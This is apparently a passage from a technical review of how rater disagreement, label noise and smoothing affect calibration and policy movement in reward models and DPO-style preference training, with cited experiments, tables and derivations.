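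In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the confidence of a trained image classifier by temperature scaling, which divides all of its scores by a single number $T$. A higher $T$ makes the predictions less confident. They chose $T$ using 5,000 images with about 50 human labels each. Using all the labels gave a $T$ of 3.18 and left a calibration error of 1.51%, while using one randomly chosen label per image gave a $T$ of 3.17 and an error of 1.53%. One noisy label per image was enough because temperature scaling fits only one number, so it cannot memorize 5,000 labels.

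A reward model has billions of parameters instead of one, so it could fall anywhere between these extremes. In an experiment with a full network, the benefit faded quickly.

### A direct test on CIFAR-10H

Tao and colleagues used images from CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 human labels to each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some are blurry enough that people disagree about what they show. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a network from scratch on 80% of these images and tested it on the rest. They varied only how the network received the human labels.

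In one version, the network trained on soft labels that gave the full split of votes for each image. In another, it trained on a hard label drawn at random from those votes at the start of each pass. The researchers also tried the majority label and label smoothing. The table gives averages over ten runs. Loss measures fit to the human votes on the test images, and lower is better. Uncertainty match is the correlation between how unsure the model is about an image and how much people disagree about it.

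| Training labels | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error | Uncertainty match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Fresh hard labels | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |

Fresh hard labels and soft labels gave practically identical results, as the identity predicts. Majority voting discarded the disagreement and had nearly four times the calibration error, with almost no change in accuracy. Smoothing recovered less than half of the difference in loss between majority voting and the real votes, and the model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement less well than it did with majority voting.

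Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then drew new labels less often. The loss was 0.503 with a new draw on every pass, 0.546 when they kept each draw for 5 passes, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. The 50-pass version lost about three quarters of the advantage over majority voting. Training lasted 200 passes, so even that version would have trained on four draws for each image. A typical preference dataset has only one draw per item, though developers may also make far fewer passes over it.

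Another test gave each image the vote distribution of some other image, which kept the overall amount of disagreement the same but broke the connection between the votes and the pictures. Accuracy fell to about 12%, barely better than guessing among ten categories. The researchers conclude that disagreement has to be matched to the right example. But the test is too severe to show whether mild random noise can reduce a model's overconfidence. It destroys nearly all the information in the labels, because most images end up with votes for the wrong object, whereas flipping 10% of preference labels leaves the other 90% intact.

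The same test shows that a poor classifier can have a low calibration error. The network with shuffled labels had a calibration error of only 0.029, less than half that of majority voting, because its very low accuracy was matched by low confidence.

Soft labels lost their advantage when each image had only a few votes. When the researchers kept five votes, fresh hard labels gave a loss of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. A soft label based on five votes is a rough estimate of what people think, and if it never changes, a network can memorize it too. Hard labels did better in all 12 such comparisons, but each used only five runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the pattern holds, it matters for datasets like MultiPref, which has four raters per pair.

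### Noise in the training steps

Noisy labels have effects beyond their average. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and drawing labels at random makes each step slightly erratic. Some theorists argue that this randomness itself regularizes the network.

For a two-class example, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is $q - p$ with a soft label of $p$. With a hard label drawn at random, the slope is $q - 1$ or $q$, depending on the draw. The average is still $q - p$, but there is now a variance of

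$$p(1-p)$$

The variance of a label drawn at random from the raters is zero for a unanimous pair, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0.25 for an even one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the corresponding variation in their network and found a correlation of 0.94 with human disagreement. Random labels thus cause the most variation in the network on the images that people find ambiguous.

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well. Some of these are called flat minima, because the loss rises only slowly when the weights change slightly. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) summarizes results by Blanc and colleagues and by Damian and colleagues, who showed that training with label noise drifts toward flat minima at a rate proportional to the noise variance and to the square of the step size. According to *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023), fresh random noise works approximately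 like a penalty on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) extends the analysis to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

At first sight, the curvature measurements on CIFAR-10H fit this account. In its steepest direction, the loss had a curvature of about 105 after training on fresh hard labels and 242 after training on soft labels. Total curvature was about 1,630 with hard labels and 4,950 with soft labels.

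However, randomness doesn't seem to cause the low curvature. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh had the network cycle through each image's votes in a fixed order, with no randomness in the labels during training, the curvature was just as low, at about 102. Perhaps it is enough for the labels to keep changing. Flatness also had no obvious benefit. Hard and soft labels gave the same loss when all the votes were available, and the flattest network, with a curvature of 18, was the useless one trained on shuffled labels. Hard labels did make the network slightly better at recognizing images unlike those it had trained on. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) describes the idea that flat minima generalize better as a hypothesis with some early experimental support.

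For several other reasons, jitter may not restrain reward models much. Some of the theory covers only simple networks that predict numbers, and *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) lists classification as an open problem for its own analysis. The effect also depends on the square of the step size, and fine-tuning a language model takes small steps. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used a step size of 0.1, while Kohli fine-tuned a language model with 0.00002. Their training algorithms differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Finally, memorization also removes this restraint, because once a model predicts a fixed label with near certainty, the slope is close to zero and the jitter on that example stops.

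### Real disagreement compared with uniform softening

If disagreement helped only by making labels softer, smoothing would help just as much without the extra ratings. Kohli tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli fine-tuned a language model on the majority labels, on the full distribution of the 100 judgments, and on majority labels smoothed at five rates.

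Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the human splits on average. The KL divergence between them was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 at the best smoothing rate, and 0.136 when the human splits were used as labels. But smoothing didn't help the model identify the sentence pairs people disagreed on. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.487 with majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing, and 0.643 with the human splits. Kohli got a similar result with a second model.

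Dividing the test items into thirds by how much people disagreed about them shows where smoothing goes wrong:

| KL divergence from human splits | Least contested third | Middle third | Most contested third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing at 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing at 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Real splits | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

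Heavy smoothing did best on the most contested items and worst on the clearest ones. Even smoothing at 0.3 did worse than plain majority labels on items where people mostly agreed. Random flips have the same average target as smoothing, so they should also help somewhat on contested items but lower the model's confidence unnecessarily on clear ones.

Measuring how people actually split on each item takes many raters. With three people per item, Kohli's model got 81% of the possible improvement in average fit but only 51% of the possible improvement in identifying contested items. Reaching 89% took 20 people. In a smaller test with safety ratings of chatbot conversations, which have just two labels, three raters yielded 90% and 62%, respectively. A model can therefore learn roughly how much people disagree overall from preference datasets with three to five raters per item, but much less about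 which items they disagree on.

Another cheap substitute is to have a model produce the soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this with images that each blended two handwritten digits and had label probabilities from a model. They asked people to relabel a sample of these images and some ordinary MNIST digits, and got about six judgments per image. People's most common answer differed from the original label on about 33% of the blended images.

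In earlier work, the new labels also corrected old mistakes, which can make soft labels look better than they are. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained networks on the new majority labels, which had the same corrections but no soft probabilities. On the contested blended images, the KL divergence from human judgments was 1.61 for a network trained on the model's labels, 0.91 with the new majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels. Correcting mistakes accounted for a good part of the improvement, but including human uncertainty reduced the divergence much further.

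Networks trained on the model's labels were also too confident on images that people disagreed about. Their average confidence on contested blended images was 0.82, compared with 0.61 for networks trained on human soft labels, and it had almost no relationship with how unsure people were. The networks were deliberately small, which limits memorization, and the finding concerns only one way of generating labels. Still, it gives developers a reason to check an AI judge's stated probabilities against human votes before treating them as a measure of human disagreement.

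### Recalibration after training

Developers may not need to train on rater disagreement if they can correct a model's confidence afterward. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured how well such correction works on 9,553 Instagram comments. Five people had rated each comment as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments.

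The researchers began with a model trained on majority labels and scored how far its predictions were from the raters' splits, using the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. The model scored 0.294. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of what people think. They then improved the model in steps and recorded how much of the gap between those two scores each step had closed:

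| Method | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Flexible adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-number adjustment, fitted to the raters' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on the splits, plus that adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling, which divides every model score by one number, closed half the gap, though the benefit varied from one dataset to another. It closed 63% of the gap on a dataset about irony and 27% on one about abusive messages to chatbots. Training on the raters' splits added only 3 percentage points to the gain from temperature scaling. Label smoothing during training improved the evaluation score only to 0.271 without temperature scaling, and made almost no difference when the two were combined.

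This weakens the case that noisy labels are a necessary safeguard, because dividing a classifier's scores by a single number $T$, chosen after training, has much of the same effect on average confidence. A reward model's scores can also be divided by $T$, which is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $T$ in the formula for the best policy.

Recalibration can't identify the contested items. Dividing all of a two-class model's scores by the same number doesn't change how its predictions rank by certainty. Kohli found that temperature scaling barely changed the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement. In the cyberbullying study, the model's uncertainty was almost useless for picking out contested comments, and neither recalibration nor training on the raters' splits fixed that. The number of raters could explain why the failure of the splits seems to conflict with Kohli's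 result. Kohli had 100 raters per item, while the cyberbullying study had five, which is so few that a model has trouble learning from their disagreement and researchers have trouble telling whether it did.

Recalibration also depends on having labels that still contain the disagreement. Tao and colleagues show why with a made-up dataset in which one group of points has a true label split of 70% to 30%. They trained a small network on majority labels, so every point in that group had the same label, and then also fitted a temperature to majority labels. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the true splits, because the fitted temperature was below 1 and made the network more confident.

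The effect was similar but milder on real data. On ChaosNLI, one model began with a calibration error of 27.8%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 10.6% with majority labels and to 2.8% with one randomly chosen human label per item. On CIFAR-10H, the error after scaling was 4.3% with majority labels and about 1.5% with random ones. A more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels did no better, so the remaining error came from the labels rather than the method. A developer who cleans a preference dataset would need to set aside some of the original labels to recalibrate the reward model later.

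## Does disagreement limit how far a policy moves?

In principle, unless raters agree unanimously about two answers, there is a finite limit on how far training should shift a policy from one toward the other. But the limit is loose enough that, with a common setting of the KL penalty, a policy that began with no preference between two answers will almost never give the one that a quarter of raters prefer. Developers can also cancel most of the effect of noisy labels by retuning the penalty, perhaps without realizing it.

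### Why unanimity defeats the KL penalty

The argument comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who wrote down a general objective that covers both DPO and the longer pipeline with a reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The policy generates the answer $y$, which is compared with an answer $y'$ from the model that supplied the training comparisons. The function $\Psi$ converts the probability $p$ that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ into a score. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both standard methods have the same best policy as this objective with $\Psi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds that the rater prefers $y$.

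Small changes in probability produce large changes in log-odds near certainty. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 75% adds 1.10 to its log-odds, and raising it from 97% to 99% adds 1.12. Raising it from 99% to 100% adds an infinite amount.

Now take two answers, $A$ and $B$, where a share $p$ of raters prefer $A$. The gap between their scores is the log-odds of $p$, and the best policy under a KL penalty divides every score gap by $\beta$. So

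$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term on the right is the policy's starting point and the second is how far training moves it. The movement is finite for any $p$ between 0 and 1. At $p = 1$ it is infinite, and the best policy never writes $B$, however large $\beta$ is. The penalty can't prevent this because it is finite and can't offset an infinite reward. If the reference policy writes $A$ and $B$ equally often, for example, the penalty for dropping $B$ altogether is only $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$.

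Unanimous pairs occur in practice. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of math problems, where one solution is right and the other is wrong. The two solutions often share much of their text, so pushing the wrong one's probability toward zero can make the model worse overall.

### How loose the limit is

In terms of odds rather than logarithms, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing $A$ instead of $B$ by

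$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows this factor for two settings of $\beta$, along with how often the policy would choose $A$ over $B$ if the reference policy wrote them equally often.

| Raters who prefer A | Odds factor, β = 0.5 | Policy chooses A | Odds factor, β = 0.1 | Policy chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 69% | 58 | 98.3% |
| 75% | 9 | 90% | 59,049 | 99.998% |
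| 90% | 81 | 98.8% | 3.5 billion | nearly 100% |
| 100% | unlimited | 100% | unlimited | 100% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy would match the raters exactly, and any lower value exaggerates the majority's preference. With the three-to-one necklace vote, the policy would choose the long answer one time in ten at $\beta = 0.5$, but only about once in 59,000 attempts at $\beta = 0.1$. Disagreement technically still limits the policy at $\beta = 0.1$, but the limit is very weak.

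Small changes in token probabilities can produce factors this large. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a 70-token answer, raising every token's probability by 17% multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 59,000. The same factor can apply to a whole style of answer. If every short answer outscores every long one by the same gap, the policy's odds of writing a short answer rather than a long one change by the full factor.

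But the formula describes an ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the exact match between rewards and policies holds for a tabular policy, which can set the probability of every answer separately. A language model generally can't do this because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers.

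How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that lowering $\beta$ also weakens each training step, because the slope of DPO's loss is proportional to $\beta$. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model at a fixed learning rate, the policy moved farthest from the reference at $\beta = 0.002$, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. It barely moved at the lowest values of $\beta$.

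Kruzhilov models training as stopping on a pair once the slope falls below a fixed tolerance, about 0.0006 in this test. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on a unanimous pair would stop at a score gap of about 5.1, where the model gives the winner a 99.4% chance of being preferred. So when training is short, unanimous pairs also have a finite limit, though it is much looser than the gap of 1.1 set by a three-to-one vote.

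### Random flips act like a larger β

Random label flips bring the labels for every pair closer to an even split, but the majority still favors the same answer if the flip rate is below 50%. The next table shows the effect of a 10% flip rate at $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the $\beta$ that would produce the same policy from labels without flips.

| Raters who prefer A | Labels that favor A | Odds factor without flips | Odds factor with flips | Equivalent β |
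|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 58 | 25 | 0.126 |
| 75% | 70% | 59,049 | 4,784 | 0.130 |
| 90% | 82% | 3.5 billion | 3.8 million | 0.145 |
| 100% | 90% | unlimited | 3.5 billion | none |

On contested pairs, then, the flips have roughly the same effect as raising $\beta$ by 25% to 45%. Kruzhilov reaches a similar equivalence by showing that the $\beta$ in DPO's loss is the KL coefficient divided by a measure of how noisy the raters are, which the usual derivation sets to 1. The same $\beta$ therefore corresponds to a stronger KL penalty when the raters are noisier.

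A team can cancel this effect without knowing it exists. Teams commonly try several values of $\beta$ and keep the one that gives the best policy. If $\beta = 0.1$ would have been best on clean labels, a team with 10% of its labels flipped might settle on 0.077, which almost exactly restores the original factor for three-to-one pairs. Rescaling the reward model's scores to a standard spread before reinforcement learning does something similar.

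The cancellation is only approximate. At $\beta = 0.077$, pairs with a 90% majority get only about a tenth of their original factor, and pairs with a 60% majority get slightly more than theirs. Unanimous pairs still have a finite limit, but it is over 2 trillion, so it hardly matters. To correct every pair, a developer would need a different $\beta$ for each. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes something close to this, setting $\beta$ for each pair according to how reliable the preference seems.

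This equivalence also depends on errors being equally common in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* gives a more general formula with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose 60% of raters prefer $A$ but choose the wrong label 30% of the time, while the other 40% prefer $B$ and choose the wrong label 5% of the time. Only 44% of the labels then favor $A$, so training moves the policy toward $B$. This could happen if $A$ is long and its strengths come near the end, where tired raters miss them. Changing $\beta$ would not fix this, because $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves, not its direction.

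### One label per pair

These calculations use the true share of raters who prefer $A$, but a training set has only a sample of votes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100%. At that preference, the votes are unanimous for one response or the other on 41% of pairs with four raters, 52% with three, and all pairs with one.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a policy that can fit each pair separately, because no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has its own parameter for each answer. They prove that under DPO, the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's then grows without limit at any $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only affects how quickly this happens. They argue that this setting is more realistic than it sounds, because preference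 datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and language models have billions of parameters.

Disagreement can therefore restrain the policy only if the model connects one pair with another. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy experiment that used three answers and one label for each pair: $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$, and $A$ beats $C$. DPO learned to choose $A$ every time, at every $\beta$ they tried.

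If one label in that dataset were wrong, only one of the three possible errors would restrain the policy. If the label for $A$ and $C$ flips, the three labels form a cycle. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy doesn't move at all, whatever $\beta$ is, so the policy learns nothing from the labels. If the label for $B$ and $C$ flips instead, $A$ still beats both of the others and the policy still always chooses it. If the label for $A$ and $B$ flips, $B$ beats both of the others and the policy always chooses $B$.

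A language model falls somewhere between isolated pairs and this three-answer example, depending on how much it memorizes.

Even a well-estimated limit applies only to the ratio between two answers' probabilities. DPO's loss depends on how likely the winner is relative to the loser, so both can become rare while probability moves to a third answer, even when raters split three to one, as they did on the necklace answers. Fisch and colleagues show that the best policies under DPO's loss include some that put nearly all their probability on text outside the training data. In a simplified language model that ignores word order, training shifts probability toward text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

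### Why a separate reward model may help

Under this theory, the longer pipeline should have the same problem, since a reward model trained on unanimous labels can also always fit them better by widening the score gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the pipeline does better in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Developers regularize it, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty keeps working when they train the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat the point in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, calling the learned reward function an important source of regularization.

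This explanation counts against the idea that disagreement is the safeguard. If the policy is restrained because the reward model is underfitted, thoroughly cleaning the labels might not remove the restraint.

Fisch and colleagues reintroduce a reward model while keeping DPO's simple training. They first train a reward model on the preference pairs, then train the policy so that its log-ratio gaps, multiplied by $\beta$, match the reward model's score gaps. Because any real reward model gives finite scores, the policy always has a finite target, but that target can still be very large. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% preference, multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about $9 \times 10^{19}$. The protection the reward model gives therefore depends on how underfitted it is.

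Their experiments tested a different kind of protection. They used a reward model to relabel pairs of summaries, then built training sets in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Their methods did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, especially a version that also guards against errors in the reward model. This is evidence that explicit reward models can help when preference data has a length bias. The experiments don't show whether underfitting was the reason, and the researchers didn't vary how much raters disagreed.

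### Putting a limit in the objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to pay the policy in probability instead of log-odds. In their general objective this means setting $\Psi(p) = p$, and they call the result identity preference optimization, or IPO. A certain win is then worth 1 and an even chance is worth 0.5, so no answer can earn an infinite payoff. For each comparison, the loss is proportional to

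$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but IPO's loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it, so the penalty again limits how far the policy moves, even when raters are unanimous. If all raters prefer one of two answers that the reference policy writes equally often, the best policy under IPO gives the preferred answer 99.3% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, 73% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 52.5% at $\beta = 5$.

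When raters split, their labels pull $h$ in opposite directions and the best compromise is $h = (p - 0.5)/\beta$. Disagreement still reduces how far the policy moves, but it is no longer the only thing keeping the movement finite:

| Raters who prefer A | DPO odds factor, β = 0.1 | IPO odds factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 59,049 | 12 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | unlimited | 148 |

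With IPO, the equivalence between random flips and a larger $\beta$ is exact. Flips multiply $p - 0.5$ by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ on every pair, including unanimous ones, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A 10% flip rate at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same best policy as clean labels at $\beta = 0.125$. A developer using IPO can therefore limit how far the policy moves by raising $\beta$ instead of relying on random flips.

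The original evidence for IPO came from toy problems with two to four answers. In the three-answer experiment, IPO kept the policy close to the reference when the penalty was strong, while DPO did not. The researchers left tests on language models to later work.

### Preference collapse

A policy can lose a minority's preference even when the reward model represents it perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and point out that without a KL penalty even a 51% majority can cause it.

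A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't make the policy match the raters' preferences. With an even reference policy, a 51% majority among raters becomes a 60% preference in the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. Xiao and colleagues also describe a case where people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model expresses the preference as 90% to 10%. With an even reference policy, a $\beta$ of about 0.39 would be enough to cause that.

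The reference policy also adds bias. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy favors apples by nine to one, the raters' 70% preference for apples becomes 95%. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early, a common way to limit overfitting, can't entirely remove the bias, because training moves the policy toward the wrong target from the start.

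Their solution replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. With the right weight on the bonus, the best policy gives each answer in proportion to the preferences the reward model has learned. In practice, they had to restrict the method to text that resembles natural language. The method reduced the distance between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Neither policy came close to matching, and this distance compares the policy with a reward model, not with people.

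### Stronger penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak even when rewards are finite. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself, whereas the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm. If rewards span a range of $R$, the KL penalty lets the policy multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

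In one of their examples, the reference policy gives a decent answer half the time and each of two rare answers 5% of the time. One rare answer is excellent and the other is bad, but the training data includes neither, so the reward model may mix them up. If it does, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ under the KL penalty gives the bad answer 94% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty added, that falls to 26%, and the policy mostly gives the decent answer.

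The policy went wrong on the two rare answers, which nobody had rated. Disagreement among raters couldn't have helped there, because a split vote can directly limit confidence only about answers that people compared.

Some honest disagreement among raters makes it easier to estimate how much better one answer is than another. Huang and colleagues bound how much worse their policy can be than a good alternative, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model. When one answer is far better than another, almost all raters prefer it, so measuring the size of the gap takes a great many labels. Their proof assumes a finite range of rewards, so it does not cover complete unanimity.

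### Repeated rounds of training

Limiting how far a policy moves in each round of training may not limit how far it moves over many rounds. Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest policy and make that policy the new reference. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze this loop for IPO and find that it can collapse onto extreme policies when preferences have a clear order, or oscillate when they form a cycle. They report similar behavior for DPO.

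Suppose there are only two answers and raters prefer one of them three to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, IPO can multiply the odds of the majority's answer by about 1.6 in one round. If every round starts from the previous round's policy, the factor is 148 after ten rounds and about 22,000 after twenty. The shift keeps growing even though the raters disagree just as much in every round, because each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy. Chen and colleagues also identify settings under which the loop stays stable. In the two-answer case, keeping the original reference policy is enough, because the total shift then never exceeds that of a single round.

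## Is deliberate smoothing better than accidental noise?

Deliberate smoothing limits a model's confidence more reliably than random label errors do, because it works on every pair even if the model memorizes the labels. In most tests of DPO, though, it has lowered answer quality or made little difference. Methods that treat each pair differently have done better, but often by making the model learn faster from clear pairs or by reversing labels that look wrong, rather than by making the model less certain about contested pairs.

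### Two losses that pull in opposite directions

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It mixes in a little of the loss for the reversed label. If $d$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, ordinary DPO has a loss of $-\log\sigma(d)$, and the conservative loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

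where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate that the developer assumes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed subtracting the reversed label's loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The conservative loss is lowest at $\sigma(d) = 1-\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 10\%$ no gap $d$ should grow past 2.20. Ordinary DPO has the same expected loss when clean labels flip at random at rate $\varepsilon$, so on average the flips are equivalent to smoothing.

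Robust DPO cancels the flips. If $A$ is the ordinary loss on the correct label and $B$ is the loss on its reverse, the average robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A-\varepsilon B\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B-\varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=A$$

The best prediction therefore returns to the raters' true split. With $\varepsilon$ set to 10%, the best predictions are:

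| Method and labels | Unanimous pair | Pair split three to one |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 100% | 75% |
| DPO, 10% flips | 90% | 70% |
| Conservative DPO, no flips | 90% | 70% |
| Conservative DPO, 10% flips | 82% | 66% |
| Robust DPO, 10% flips | 100% | 75% |

These are averages over many draws of each label. The methods behave differently when a model memorizes one fixed label per pair. Accidental flips then put no limit on any gap. Conservative DPO still stops at 90% on every pair, including those with the wrong label. Under robust DPO, the loss on a single label falls without limit as the gap widens, and its slope never shrinks below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at a 10% flip rate and 2 at 40%. The slope of the ordinary DPO loss shrinks to zero.

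Robust DPO can also treat sincere disagreement as error. If raters sincerely split three to one on the necklace answers and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 25%, the method counts all the dissent as mistakes, and the best prediction becomes a 100% preference for the majority's answer. Even when the minority labels really are mistakes, correcting for them takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

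### Tests of uniform smoothing

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average true reward of the finished policies:

| Pipeline | Ordinary loss, no flips | Ordinary loss, 40% flips | Conservative loss, 40% flips | Robust loss, 40% flips |
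|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse but improved the longer pipeline. Perhaps it kept the longer pipeline's reward model from fitting incorrect labels, while in DPO it mainly kept the policy closer to its starting point. Restoring confidence worked best in both pipelines, which is unsurprising when every pair has a clear winner and every dissenting label is an error.

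The researchers also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without adding noise. With Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. They chose the assumed flip rate of 10% because it suited robust DPO, so conservative DPO might have done better at another rate.

A newer comparison also found no benefit from smoothing. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI, and compared conservative with ordinary DPO on seven test sets. Conservative DPO lost 18 of the 21 comparisons and won 46.1% of the time on average. But the 21 results come from only three models trained with conservative DPO, and ordinary DPO varies about as much from run to run. Three ordinary DPO runs with different random seeds averaged 47.6%, 46.9% and 41.3%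 against a fixed DPO run on three of the test sets. So the comparison is better evidence that smoothing didn't help than that it did harm.

### Softening that depends on the pair

A developer can also smooth contested pairs more than clear ones. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) explain in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* that training steps based on a single hard label are right on average but vary widely, and that smoothing reduces this variance but adds bias. The best amount of smoothing depends on how uncertain the label is, and by one of their measures it equals the share of dissenting raters.

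Most datasets have too few labels per pair to measure that share, so confidence-aware label smoothing estimates it during training. It groups pairs by the model's confidence and counts how often the recorded label differs from the model's prediction in each group. If 25% of the labels differ at some confidence level, pairs at that level get a smoothing weight of 25%.

The result is too cautious on contested pairs because it counts the dissent twice. On a pair split three to one, a quarter of the labels already favor the other answer, and smoothing then moves a quarter of each label's weight to the opposite answer. The best prediction becomes $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%$ instead of 75%. A unanimous pair gets no smoothing, so the gap between its two scores has no finite limit.

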